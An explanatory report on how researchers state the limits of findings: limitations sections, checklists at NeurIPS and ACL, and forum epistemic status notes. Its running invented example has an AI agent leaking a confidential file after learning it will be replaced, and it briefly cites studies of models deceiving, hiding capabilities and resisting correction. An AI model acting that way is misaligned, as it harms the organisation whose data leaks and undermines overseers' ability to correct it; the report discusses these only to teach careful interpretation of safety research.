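# Limitations sections, epistemic status notes and statements of what a result does not show

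## What the three conventions are and what problem they address

Researchers who publish a finding usually also say how far to trust it. In machine learning and AI safety, they commonly do this in one of three ways. Many papers have a limitations section, usually near the end, describing what weakens or bounds the findings. Writers on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum often open a post with an epistemic status, a short note on how sure they are, on what grounds, or how much work they put in. Some AI safety papers also include an explicit statement of what the result does not show. Each of these is a caveat, meaning any statement that weakens or bounds a claim, wherever it appears.

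All three conventions address the same problem. The models, tasks, people and conditions in an experiment limit what its authors can claim from the result. People tend to repeat the claim without those limits, which are dull and take longer to explain. An example is the work by METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, on the length of tasks that AI agents complete. The finding concerned software tasks that a program can score automatically, but many readers applied it to all tasks, even though the paper discussed its limits at length.

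### An invented example

The following study and its numbers are invented. Researchers build a simulated office with a mailbox and files, and have an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by sending email) work there as an assistant. In every run, the agent reads a message announcing that a newer system will replace it, then continues its work. In 24 of 80 runs, it sends a confidential file to an outside address, a leak rate of 30% with a 95% interval of about 21% to 41%.

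Here is the finding as a bare headline:

> AI agents leak company files when facing replacement

The headline generalizes from one model to AI agents and from a mock office to a company. It also omits that the agent did not share the file in 56 of the 80 runs. This is overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence supports. The opposite fault, underclaiming, would be to write that the study has no bearing on real agents, when it showed that one model will sometimes share the file under some conditions.

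### The limitations section and the paper checklist

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) describes limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. It distinguishes these from research ethics, which concerns harm to the people a study involves, and from broader impacts, which concern later effects on society. In this report, a limitations section addresses whether a finding is right and how widely it applies, so a paragraph on possible misuse does not count.

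The main users are authors of conference papers, in some fields because they must be: natural language processing made the section compulsory at two of its largest conferences, EMNLP in 2022 and ACL in 2023, as Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Limits Us?* It sits before the references and, under the rules of ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for those conferences, outside the page limit. For the invented study it might read:

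> **Limitations.** We tested one model in one simulated office. The agent could take only a few actions, one of which was leaking the file. It may have recognised that it was being tested. We did not run the simulation without the replacement message, so we cannot say that the message caused the leaks.

A limitations section can also be much less useful. Smith and colleagues cite a classification by Lingard and Watling, who found that some researchers confess their flaws and ask the reviewers' pardon, some mention a flaw only to dismiss it, and some consider how the flaw affects the finding. "Our office was simulated, as is usual in work of this kind" is an example of the second kind. It is true, but readers can't learn from it how simulation might have affected the 30% figure.

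Alongside the limitations section, authors often complete a paper checklist, a fixed list of questions on claims, limitations, reproducibility and ethics that they answer when they submit. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires one at the end of the PDF, after the references and any appendices. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and NeurIPS advises those who answer yes to point to the relevant section. For the file-leak study, the limitations entry would be something like "Yes, see Section 6". That helps a reviewer check the authors' work, but readers still have to turn to Section 6 for the actual limits. The checklist also covers whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match what the authors found and how far they can expect it to generalise.

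### The epistemic status note

An epistemic status sits at the very top of a post, before the argument. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Epistemic status*, adopts a definition in which the note covers the author's confidence, the reputation the author would stake on the post, and the tests the thesis has passed. Its suggestions for what to include are the author's possible biases, the real reasons for the belief (which may differ from the evidence on display), qualifications, hours spent, and who gave feedback. If the researchers behind the invented study wrote it up as a forum post, they might begin:

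> **Epistemic status:** I'm fairly confident about the 30% for this set-up, since I read all 80 transcripts, but much less sure that we can infer anything from it about other models. I spent about three weeks on this. Two colleagues read a draft, and one of them thinks the scenario is rigged.

Some of this would never appear in a conference paper. The colleague's complaint is useful to readers, as is knowing that the author is more confident in one claim than the other, but the note leaves out the missing comparison runs. An epistemic status describes how confident the author is and why, so it cannot include flaws the author has not thought of. Limitations sections have the same weakness, though a checklist or a reviewer may prompt the author to think of a flaw.

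### The statement of what a result does not show

This third convention is the least standardised. Authors of AI safety papers use it by choice, and they usually put it close to the finding. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on what tests of a model's behaviour can establish, has a labelled paragraph, "Scope and Non-Claims", in its introduction, where the authors disclaim any attempt to detect or induce deceptive intent. The introduction to a trial of AI coding tools by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, likewise spells out conclusions that the results "do *not* imply". In the invented case:

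> In one simulated office, one model leaked a confidential file in 24 of 80 runs (30%; 95% interval 21% to 41%) after reading that a newer system would replace it. This result does not show how often deployed agents leak files or that the model was trying to avoid replacement.

A limitations section leaves the last step of the reasoning to the reader. If it includes "We tested one model in one simulated office", the reader still has to work out that the 30% is not an estimate for the agent in their own company's mailbox. In an explicit statement of what the result does not show, the authors name that mistaken inference and rule it out. But they have to guess which mistakes readers will make, and they will miss some. A reader may then assume that any inference the authors did not rule out is fine.

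### Three kinds of doubt

The interval of 21% to 41% addresses only one of the doubts a careful reader should have, although it looks like a complete statement of uncertainty.

That doubt comes from sampling error. If the agent has some fixed probability of leaking in this office, the leak rate in 80 runs will usually differ from it by chance. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 0.051 for 0.30 and 80 runs. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives roughly 20% to 40%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives the 21% to 41% used here. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate for this model, in this office, with this message. With 8,000 runs and the same 30% result, the interval would narrow to about 29% to 31%.

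Under NeurIPS's guidelines, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture. This matters in the file-leak study, where the interval captures chance variation between runs but would not widen if the researchers had picked an unusual model or written a leading prompt.

Internal validity is whether the study correctly measured what happened in its own setting. Suppose the scoring program counted any outgoing email with the file attached as a leak, but in 9 of the 24 cases the agent had attached it by mistake. The count of real leaks would fall to 15, or about 19%, which is below the bottom of the interval. The missing comparison is a more serious problem. If the agent would have leaked in 30% of runs without a replacement message, the message doesn't explain the leaks, even if the count is correct.

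A study can also demonstrate a behaviour without settling how to interpret it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including strategic deception. The review found repeated demonstrations of deception but left open whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in an artificial prompt. If an agent leaks a file because the scenario reads like a thriller, the leak still happened, but the reason matters a good deal for predicting what the agent will do next.

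External validity is whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it, for example in another model or in a real company with real consequences. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 35 staged scenarios for agent misbehavior, and no two models had the same pattern of vulnerability. This variation alone makes a 30% leak rate from one model in one office weak evidence of the rate for agents in general.

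Uuk and colleagues had three co-authors independently rate each of the 19 studies on criteria including external validity, and settled differences by majority vote. No study received a high rating for external validity. The reviewers attributed this to artificial and simplified test conditions. They added that a high rating may be out of reach for responsible research on the most dangerous behaviours, since nobody should test an agent on real confidential files. They also warned that limited external validity could make the real risk look smaller than it is. Readers of a caveat can easily forget that poor external validity leaves the real-world rate unknown, so it could be higher than 30% as well as lower.

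With 8,000 runs, the file-leak study would still have all these internal and external problems, and the narrow interval might make them harder to notice.

### The path from paper to reader

Few people learn of a finding from the full paper. Most see it after several rewritings, each by someone with less space and often less knowledge of the study, and qualifications can disappear along the way without anyone lying. Suppose the invented paper's abstract reports that "an AI agent leaked a confidential file in 30% of runs after learning of its replacement". The abstract has dropped the word "simulated", though nothing in the sentence is false. The laboratory's announcement shortens that to a post with a bar chart. A journalist, or an AI model answering someone's question, then produces something close to the bare headline.

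In writing about how it presents its results, METR said that titles and abstracts cannot hold all the caveats, and that if researchers do not write a short version, people with less context will. It expected many people to see only a shared graph, so it put context in the graph's title and subtitle. The table shows where each convention can be lost.

| Stage | Limitations section | Epistemic status | Statement of what the result does not show |
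|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | There, but near the end, after many readers have stopped | There, at the top of the post | There, close to the finding |
| Abstract or opening summary | Gone, unless the authors carry a point forward | Gone if the author moves the post into a paper without it | Kept only if the authors repeat it |
| Announcement or shared graph | Gone, unless someone copies a point across | Gone if people quote the body of the post alone | Competes for space with the finding |
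| News story or AI summary | Depends on whether the writer or model uses the end of the paper | Depends on whether the writer or model treats it as content | Easy to find, and easy to cut |
| Reader | May never open the paper | May read it and trust the post too much anyway | May remember the finding and forget its bounds |

Authors can prevent some of the losses at the announcement stage, since they usually write the announcement or help with it, but they mostly can't prevent later ones. AI summaries are a newer stage and can introduce their own errors. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and found a trend toward more overgeneralising for most of the models tested. Some retellings keep the limit. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, Musheno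 described staged tests in which models hid capabilities and resisted correction, and immediately added that these behaviours "are not evidence that current released models are malicious".

The last row is a separate problem because a caveat can reach readers intact and still have no effect. The forum explainer on epistemic status warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite a disclaimer at the top, especially when the author is well regarded, and that the note can make writers falsely confident that they have hedged enough. It recommends repeating the uncertainty in the body of the text.

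Whether any of the three conventions works is therefore a matter of evidence, much of it from medicine, where research reports and their readers differ from those in AI. The evidence has to answer three questions:

1. Do authors disclose what matters? The researchers in the invented study could fill a limitations section with harmless remarks about sample size and never mention the missing comparison runs.
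2. Do readers adjust their beliefs? Someone who learns that the office was simulated should become less sure what the 30% means for a real company, without dismissing the 24 leaks.
3. Do caveats survive the trip into news stories and AI summaries, where most people will meet the claim?

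## The case for requiring limitations sections and checklists

The argument for requiring disclosure is that researchers have little incentive to volunteer it. If the file-leak study states that it included no trials without the replacement message, readers can interpret the 30% correctly and the next team knows which trials to run. The researchers get little of that benefit, and the disclosure gives reviewers a reason to reject their paper.

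In *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), who write as researchers and journal editors, describe the incentives around reporting limitations in medicine. The benefits of candour are mostly long-term and go to other people. Readers interpret the study correctly, conflicting studies become easier to reconcile, and later studies avoid the same flaws. The authors, meanwhile, risk hostile reviews, rejection and a worse reputation. Puhan and colleagues suspect that many authors perceive a "transparency threshold" beyond which the chance of acceptance falls, perhaps to zero. Yet nobody else can easily report the limitations for them, because the people who ran a study usually know best which way its errors push the result.

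Smith and colleagues found the same fear when they interviewed machine learning researchers for *REAL ML*. More than half of the participants raised the concern that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. One listed only three or four limitations per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Another left out limitations that could matter to society because other machine learning papers didn't mention such things. If authors decide how much to disclose by looking at other papers, a few candid authors won't change the norm.

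Some invented numbers make the incentive clearer. Suppose a paper has a flaw that its authors know about. Its chance of acceptance is 30% if the flaw never comes up, 20% if the authors disclose it, and 10% if they keep quiet and a reviewer finds it. If reviewers find such flaws with probability *q*, silence gives a chance of

0.30(1 − *q*) + 0.10*q* = 0.30 − 0.20*q*

which is better than 20% whenever *q* is below one half. So authors who expect reviewers to miss the flaw more often than not will say nothing. If the organisers persuade reviewers to go easier on candid authors, and the 20% rises to 25%, silence pays only when *q* is below a quarter.

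When disclosure is voluntary, a candid paper looks worse than equally flawed papers whose authors kept quiet. Readers also can't tell whether a paper without caveats has no serious flaws or has authors who chose not to mention them. In principle, a requirement solves both problems. But authors can still fill the section with smaller flaws and leave out the one that matters, so supporters of a requirement usually want an instruction to reviewers as well.

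Not everyone Smith and colleagues interviewed wanted more disclosure. One participant compared speculative caveats to untested health warnings for pregnant women that lasted for decades. Two said their advisers had told them they listed too many limitations. These are objections to indiscriminate lists, and a rule that only checks whether a section exists doesn't address them.

### How often authors disclosed without a rule

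The best figures on unprompted disclosure come mostly from medical journals. In *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (2007), Ioannidis searched the first 50 articles published in 2005 by each of eight journals, 400 in all. Six were the most-cited research journals and two were new open-access ones. Only 67 articles (17%) used any word for limitations in connection with their own work. Four used the word "limitation" in the abstract, and five had a separate section on limitations. Words such as "important" and "importance" appeared in 72%. Ioannidis also read the author instructions of 25 top-cited journals, and only one journal encouraged a discussion of limitations.

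The 17% is probably too low, because a word search misses authors who describe a weakness in other words. For *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013), pairs of reviewers read 300 medical papers published in 30 journals in 2007. They found no limitations in 81 papers (27%) and a median of three in the other 219. Only 16 papers (5%) had a limitation in the abstract. Reporting limitations without tempering the conclusions to match was more common than reporting none, and happened in 84% of the papers that reported any.

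Industry-supported studies acknowledged about 0.65 fewer limitations per paper than others, after adjustment for factors such as study design, sample size and journal. This is consistent with authors disclosing less when they have more at stake, but ter Riet and colleagues could not say why the gap existed. They also could not distinguish authors who feared rejection from authors who had not noticed their study's flaws. A rule about reviewers would help only those who feared rejection, while the others would need a prompt to look for flaws.

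Editors' joint guidance had suggested discussing limitations as early as 1991, according to *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a protocol for a study of leading American medical journals. CONSORT, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, has covered sources of bias since 1996. The low figures therefore came after more than a decade of advice, which is the main reason to think that advice isn't enough. There is a little evidence that firmer backing from journals helps. In *CONSORT in China*, about 33% of trial reports in seven journals that endorsed CONSORT mentioned limitations, compared with 13% in other journals. The endorsing journals may also have been better run in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the guideline.

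The incentive to keep quiet about limitations may be stronger in AI research than in medicine. Medical journals can send a paper back for revision and decide later, whereas machine learning conferences decide by a fixed date. Their decisions are also noisy. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS gave a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, who disagreed on 57% of the accepted papers. An author whose paper is near the acceptance threshold could reasonably fear that disclosing one more weakness would get it rejected. The medical percentages don't carry over to AI research, because clinical trials and benchmark papers have different flaws and readers. Smith and colleagues judged in 2022 that disclosure was still uncommon in machine learning, but gave no count.

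### How NeurIPS arrived at a checklist

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme with a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors. Pineau and colleagues, who describe the programme, list reasons why machine learning results fail to reproduce. Most involve missing information, such as unavailable code or an under-specified training procedure, but one is overclaiming, for instance from too few experiments.

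The case for checklists draws on their use in surgery and in aviation, where Boeing introduced pre-flight checklists in 1935 after a prototype crashed. The analogy works well for some items. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a paper reports its training settings, much as a pilot can check a switch. But deciding whether the paper's conclusions go beyond its evidence takes more judgement than any item on a pre-flight list.

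NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2020 required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. Language-processing conferences later chose the same design, a compulsory passage of free prose, for limitations. The NeurIPS statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. NeurIPS (2020) told authors that reviewers would check whether they had addressed the issue adequately but could not reject a paper on that basis alone. It also supplied boilerplate for theoretical work with no foreseeable impact, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

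After a year, the NeurIPS programme chairs replaced the broader impact section with a single checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics, societal impact and limitations. It included the question "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where to discuss it. They built the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions early. They also extended the page limit from eight pages to nine, but any discussion of negative impacts now had to fit within it. Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2021) read the new guidance as still expecting that discussion, while leaving its form to the authors.

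The chairs promised to tell reviewers explicitly that a "no" was sometimes fine, and that authors should be "rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about limitations. They were trying to raise the 20% in the earlier calculation.

### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist is stricter than the 2021 version. In 2021, authors could choose whether to justify an answer, and the chairs only encouraged them to publish the checklist with an accepted paper. NeurIPS now asks for a justification of one or two sentences after every answer, publishes the final checklist with the paper, and rejects papers submitted without a checklist before any reviewer reads them.

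The first question on the NeurIPS checklist is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will view any answer except yes unfavorably. The file-leak researchers left the word "simulated" out of their abstract, so they would have to add it to answer yes honestly.

The second question is "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" The answers have particular meanings. "No" means that the paper has limitations which the authors do not discuss. "Not applicable" means that it has none, which hardly any author of an experimental paper could defend. NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section without requiring one. It asks authors to consider:

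- which strong assumptions the results depend on, and what happens when those assumptions fail
- whether they tested on only a few datasets or in only a few runs
- what affects performance, such as poor lighting for a face recognition system
- computing cost, and any problems with privacy or fairness

NeurIPS also addresses the fear of rejection, telling authors that it might be worse for reviewers to find an unacknowledged limitation than for the paper to disclose it. That amounts to claiming that *q* is high, or that the penalty for being caught is heavy. Reviewers do raise many problems. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) used a language model to extract limitations from 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023, and counted six or seven per paper in the authors' text and another ten to twelve in the reviews. But the count includes any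 weakness or critique that a reviewer raised, so it can't show how often reviewers caught a flaw that the authors knew about and had left out.

The instruction to reviewers appears twice in the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, in the general advice and on the review form. In the form's "Limitations" field, reviewers write "yes" if the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work, and otherwise suggest improvements. The field has no score of its own, but under the general guidelines, reviewers judging a paper's quality should consider whether its authors are honest about its weaknesses.

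Reviewers must not mark authors down for admitting a limitation, but they may mark the paper down for the limitation itself. The handbook's scale for the overall score gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject a paper, so a reviewer who learns from the limitations section that the file-leak study tested one model may lower its score for that. This is defensible, because the flaw is real whether or not the authors disclose it, and a conference that ignored disclosed flaws would reward weak studies for listing them. But no instruction can fully protect authors, because they can still lower their score by drawing attention to a flaw that the reviewer would have missed.

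In 2026, NeurIPS added another way to reward candour. Authors now choose a contribution type when they submit, and one of the five is "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. This matters because machine learning conferences tend to favour positive findings. To qualify, the result must contradict a commonly held view and bear on an important question, and the paper must offer deeper analysis than a report that an experiment did not work. Suppose the file-leak researchers ran the missing trials and found that the agent leaked just as often without the replacement message. That could qualify if many people believed that the threat of replacement causes leaks, and if the researchers worked out what did cause them, even without finding a fix.

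### The compulsory section in language processing

Natural language processing conferences made a limitations section compulsory, an approach that NeurIPS had tried and abandoned for broader impacts. When Smith and colleagues published in 2022, they knew of no major machine learning venue that required a limitations section. That same year EMNLP began requiring a section titled "Limitations" and announced that it would automatically reject papers without one. ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), the call for papers for ACL 2023, adopted the rule in almost the same words, and EMNLP repeated it in 2023.

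The ACL organisers saw the risk of filler and told authors that just mentioning that results hold for English only was probably not what they had in mind. A better version would explain that a method works mostly for languages with limited morphology, such as English, whose words change form relatively little. This would let a researcher working on Turkish or Finnish predict that the method may work poorly for them, even though both statements may describe the same experiments. ACL also welcomed limitations such as heavy computing requirements or poor performance on long texts.

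ACL Rolling Review now lets authors discuss limitations in the limitations section but not add new experiments, figures or analysis there. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, so the ban presumably stops authors from using it as an extra page. The ban also means that if the file-leak researchers ran 20 trials without the replacement message to see how serious the gap was, they would have to report them in the main text, within the page limit, or in an appendix.

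ACL Rolling Review requires both a limitations section and a checklist, which is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. The checklist first asks whether authors described the limitations of their work, and it includes the same assurance that reviewers will not penalise honesty. Since December 2024, a badly completed checklist can lead to desk rejection, because the chairs had seen authors tick "yes" to everything, including questions irrelevant to their paper. Authors must now point to the relevant section or give a reason for their answer.

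### Finding the limitations in the first place

These rules assume that authors know what to disclose. Smith and colleagues found that junior researchers in particular struggled with this, partly because so few published papers gave them an example to follow. Some senior researchers who felt confident could name only one broad type of limitation, such as a lack of generalisability. *REAL ML* contains a four-step worksheet, developed with 30 researchers, to help authors decide what to disclose.

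1. **Sources (about 15 minutes).** Authors think about where limitations might have come from: constraints such as time or money, things that went wrong, and their own decisions. A list of decision points helps, covering matters such as datasets, metrics and the composition of the research team.
2. **Recognising (about 30 minutes).** They write down every limitation they can think of, with its type and source. The worksheet offers seven types, including fidelity (how well the set-up matches the real problem), generalisability, and robustness (whether small changes would alter the result).
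3. **Exploring (about 10 minutes for each limitation).** They note what they could have done instead, with its pros and cons, and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and the people affected need to know.
4. **Articulating (about 25 minutes).** They turn the notes into a draft.

The order came from testing. When participants began with the list of types, they fixated on the examples. Starting with sources made them review their own decisions.

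Applied to the file-leak study, the completed worksheet might look like this.

| Limitation | Type | Source | Alternatives | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runs without the replacement message | No good match | Decision about what to compare | Give the message in 40 runs and omit it in 40, at the cost of wider intervals | The 30% is a leak rate, and the message may have nothing to do with it |
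| One wording of the message | Robustness | Decision about the set-up | Try several wordings | The interval of 21% to 41% does not cover changes in wording |
| One model | Generalisability | Limited budget | Fewer runs on each of several models | The rate belongs to this model |
| A mock office | Fidelity | Decision, and no safe way to use a real company | A more realistic office | The rate in a real company could be higher or lower |

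The most serious flaw, the missing comparison, fits none of the seven types well. An early prototype of the tool had a type called "Validity/Rigor", for whether better research practices were available, but the final seven don't include it. Researchers using only the types could finish the exercise without noticing the problem. The list of decision points covers it, because it includes the approaches the researchers chose to compare and the components they removed to see what difference each made. In this study, the component to remove is the replacement message.

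With four limitations the exercise takes nearly two hours. The researchers might end up with this:

> **Limitations.** We ran no trials without the replacement message. If the agent leaks the file about as often without it, the message explains none of our 30% leak rate, and this result is not evidence that agents resist being replaced. We used one model and one wording of the message, and others could give a rate well outside our interval. The agent may have recognised the office as a test, which could have made leaks more or less common than in a real company.

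Each flaw now comes with its consequence for the claim, which most authors in the survey by ter Riet and colleagues did not carry through to their conclusions. This improvement is mainly due to the worksheet's last column.

The evidence that the tool works is thin. Four researchers used a near-final version on their own unpublished papers, and all four agreed that it better prepared them to write about limitations. All four came from the developers' institutions or were close collaborators, and nobody compared their limitations sections with ones written without the tool. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the tool still needs a proper evaluation. Several interviewees also wanted something similar for the start of a project, because they would have changed their plans if they had thought about limitations sooner. This may be the best argument for requirements of any kind, since researchers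 who know they will have to write "we ran no trials without the message" may decide to run the trials.

### A question or a section

NeurIPS and the language-processing conferences want much the same thing from authors, but the rules differ in ways that affect what readers get.

| | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must supply | An answer and a short justification | A section titled "Limitations", and a checklist answer |
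| Space | Discussion in the main text counts towards the nine pages | Outside the page limit |
| Can authors decline? | Yes, by answering "no" and giving a reason | No |
| Grounds for desk rejection | No checklist | No section, or a badly completed checklist |
| Check on the abstract | A separate question about claims | No separate question |

Page limits are one reason to require a limitations section. Smith and colleagues heard from authors who struggled to fit their limitations into the page limit, and at NeurIPS a paragraph of caveats leaves less room for results. Authors can put the discussion in an appendix instead, but NeurIPS describes appendices as optional reading for reviewers. A compulsory section also gives readers a fixed place to look for limitations.

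The yes/no question has some value because it lets authors decline openly. An author with nothing useful to add can explain why in a sentence instead of writing a paragraph of filler. But answering "yes" takes almost no effort, and the answer is true even of a paper with one trivial caveat. The compulsory section has a similar weakness, because chairs can check for a heading far more easily than they can judge the text under it. Critics therefore fear that both designs become formalities.

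The clear advantage of the NeurIPS checklist is that its question about claims covers the abstract. In the ter Riet survey, authors usually left limitations out of the abstract even when they listed several later in the paper. The file-leak researchers could satisfy the language-processing rule with the careful paragraph above and still submit an abstract that doesn't mention a simulation.

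## The case for epistemic status notes

Conference rules place a paper's limitations near the end or in a checklist after the paper. Forum writers state theirs at the top, in an epistemic status note, although no editor requires it. The practice began when one blogger labeled old texts, and its purpose changed as other writers copied it.

### From belief tags to free text

The blogger muflax explained in *Epistemic State* (2011) that the labels solved a problem with old writing. muflax did not want to delete a text after a change of mind, but a reader who found it without a label might assume that muflax still endorsed it. So each page carried a marker showing whether muflax still believed it, believed part of it or had never believed it. The marker gave no information about the evidence.

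Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who revises long pieces over many years, borrowed the system, crediting muflax in *About This Website*, and changed what it measured. Gwern kept a few labels for pages that make no real claim, such as "log" for collections of data or links, and replaced the rest with eight words for subjective probability, from "certain" through "likely" and "possible" to "impossible". The words show how well supported an essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. Most come from a list by Kesselman, who gave each term a range of percentages. Gwern uses "possible" where Kesselman had a phrase for even odds, about 46% to 55%. Readers who don't know the list could easily take "possible" to mean something much weaker.

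Issa Rice, whose personal site has similar tags, gives the same history in *Belief*, crediting the idea to Gwern, "who in turn got it from Muflax". By June 2015 Rice was quoting Gwern's explanation of the tag, which Gwern then called "belief".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large readership, wrote his epistemic status notes as free text. *Toward A Predictive Theory Of Depression* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, opens with "Total wild speculation", and *Singing The Blues*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, has "speculative". Appleton's *Epistemic Disclosure* describes him as one of the earliest well-known bloggers to use such notes. The only evidence that he got the idea from Gwern is a comment by a LessWrong user called quanticle. It replied to the LessWrong developer Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, who had proposed a standard field for the notes. According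 to quanticle, Alexander loosened Gwern's version and used it only as a disclaimer on his wildest posts, and other writers then treated the free text as a chance to be witty.

In *Epistemic Effort*, Raemon (2016) was already pleased that epistemic status notes had reached "a critical mass of adoption". The Alignment Forum, which hosts research on AI alignment, shares its posts with LessWrong, so writers brought the habit with them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the explainer *Epistemic status* collected thirteen examples in 2022. The notes have also spread outside these communities. Chris Krycho announced in a blog post, also called *Epistemic status*, that he was adding them to his own site, "shamelessly stealing" the feature from LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and Sarah Constantin's blog.

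The free-text note does the job muflax had in mind less well, because it records what the author thought on the day of posting. *Predictive coding & depression*, a LessWrong follow-up to Alexander's 2017 post, began with the note "wild speculation". Its author later stopped believing it and had to add a line above the note to say so. Without such a line, a reader of an old post can't tell whether the author still holds the view.

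### What an author can report

Authors use the same line for at least four purposes. All but one of these examples come from the collection in *Epistemic status*.

| What the author reports | A real note | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | Raemon was ">80% confident this is worth trying" | What the number rests on |
| Grounds for the belief | Someone writing about security consulting had a year in a junior role and five projects, each for a different client | How probable the author thinks the conclusion is |
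| Effort | Someone describing a work test had spent about 5 hours on it and about 3 more on editing | Whether any of the time went on checking |
| Expected use | Someone writing off the cuff "would welcome pushback and feedback" | How likely the ideas are to be right |

A probability is the most precise kind of epistemic status note, but it is often the hardest to interpret because a post usually makes several claims. Suppose the file-leak researchers are 90% sure that they counted the leaks correctly. If they did, they are 70% sure that the replacement message contributed to the leaks. If it did, they are 50% sure that it would also contribute to leaks in most other models. They are then about 32% sure of all three claims (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). Either "90% confident" or "32% confident" would be an honest note for this post, but a reader couldn't tell which claims the number covered.

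Words for confidence can mean different things to different people. In a comment on Raemon's 2016 post, the user abramdemski recalled that US intelligence analysts had worked hard to standardize terms such as "likely", but gave very different numbers when asked what the terms meant.

In response, Raemon suggested that authors report what they had done to make sure a post was accurate, instead of how confident they were in it. His examples start with having "thought about it musingly", then move up to spending five minutes by a timer looking for flaws, talking to someone whose judgement the author respects, and working out how to test the idea. The most demanding are an empirical test, a literature review and a randomised trial. In his own note, he reported five minutes of serious thought, some thought about testing, and 45 minutes of writing.

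He had planned two paragraphs, but having to fill in the note embarrassed him into doing more. Smith and colleagues' interviewees hoped for the same benefit from thinking about limitations early, although the evidence here is one author's account of one afternoon.

One commenter pointed out that five minutes from an experienced economist may be worth more than five hours from an undergraduate. Raemon replied that readers who know the author can adjust for that, and that "pretty confident" has the same problem, since experts and beginners both write it. Another commenter, Lumifer, pointed out that someone can think long and hard about an idea without ever testing it against reality, and preferred a note on how hard the idea would be to refute, on a scale from "trivial" to "never". Raemon himself foresaw that some writers would make only a token effort, such as trying something on a couple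 of people and calling it a randomised trial.

### Reasoning transparency

A one-line epistemic status note can't cover a long report with many claims. In guidance for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2017) addressed this by asking authors to state their confidence throughout the text. He called the aim reasoning transparency. A reader of any analysis wants to know "How should I update my view in response to this?", and he thought ordinary scientific papers answer that badly, partly because authors rarely say how sure they are of each claim.

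He recommended opening with a summary that links each point to the sections supporting it, and making clear which considerations matter most. He gave one of his own reports as a bad example because readers could not tell that evidence from randomised trials had played the largest part in his conclusion about carbohydrates and obesity.

For each major claim, authors should say how confident they are and what kind of support they have. Muehlhauser lists nearly twenty kinds, including a careful reading of studies the author feels able to assess, a skim of studies the author can barely assess, and a vague impression from conversations. Authors can often indicate the kind in a few words. Muehlhauser introduced one claim about sleep measurement with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and remarked that scientific papers rarely contain such phrases. He also said that some of his cost estimates came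 from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Precision is worth the trouble only for claims that matter. In a report on insomnia treatments, one writer said in the main text that his list of systematic reviews was fairly complete. In a footnote, he made this a testable prediction: he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a defined kind. Finding five would be evidence against that prediction. He gave the number to show exactly what he was claiming, and didn't ask readers to assume it was well calibrated.

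Under this guidance, the file-leak researchers would replace their one note with something like this:

> We are confident that the agent leaked the file in 24 of 80 runs, because we read every transcript. We think the replacement message contributed, but we ran no trials without it. We are guessing that other models would do the same.

This makes clear which claim a number belongs to, but it takes much more work than writing one line. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a review with 125 endnotes, which the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote about a malaria charity. He thought that level of detail probably took more work than most analysts should put in.

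### Why writers use the short note

Short epistemic status notes are still used because they are quick to write and easy to see. A forum author can write "I read all 80 transcripts but tested one model" in a minute and put it where everyone who opens the post will see it.

Authors also have less reason to hide their doubts in a post than in a conference paper, because no reviewer decides whether to accept a post. Readers can even respond well to candour. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel (2018) reported a lot of positive feedback for stating her confidence and effort, which she found hilarious because she had started doing it as a hack to publish half-baked ideas.

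She had written a piece arguing that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale, as in Singapore. She had researched it well but could argue the opposite just as easily, so she left it in a folder for years. Then a friend asked about it, and she noticed that she was happy to explain the idea in conversation because she could say how unsure she was. She realised she could do the same on her blog.

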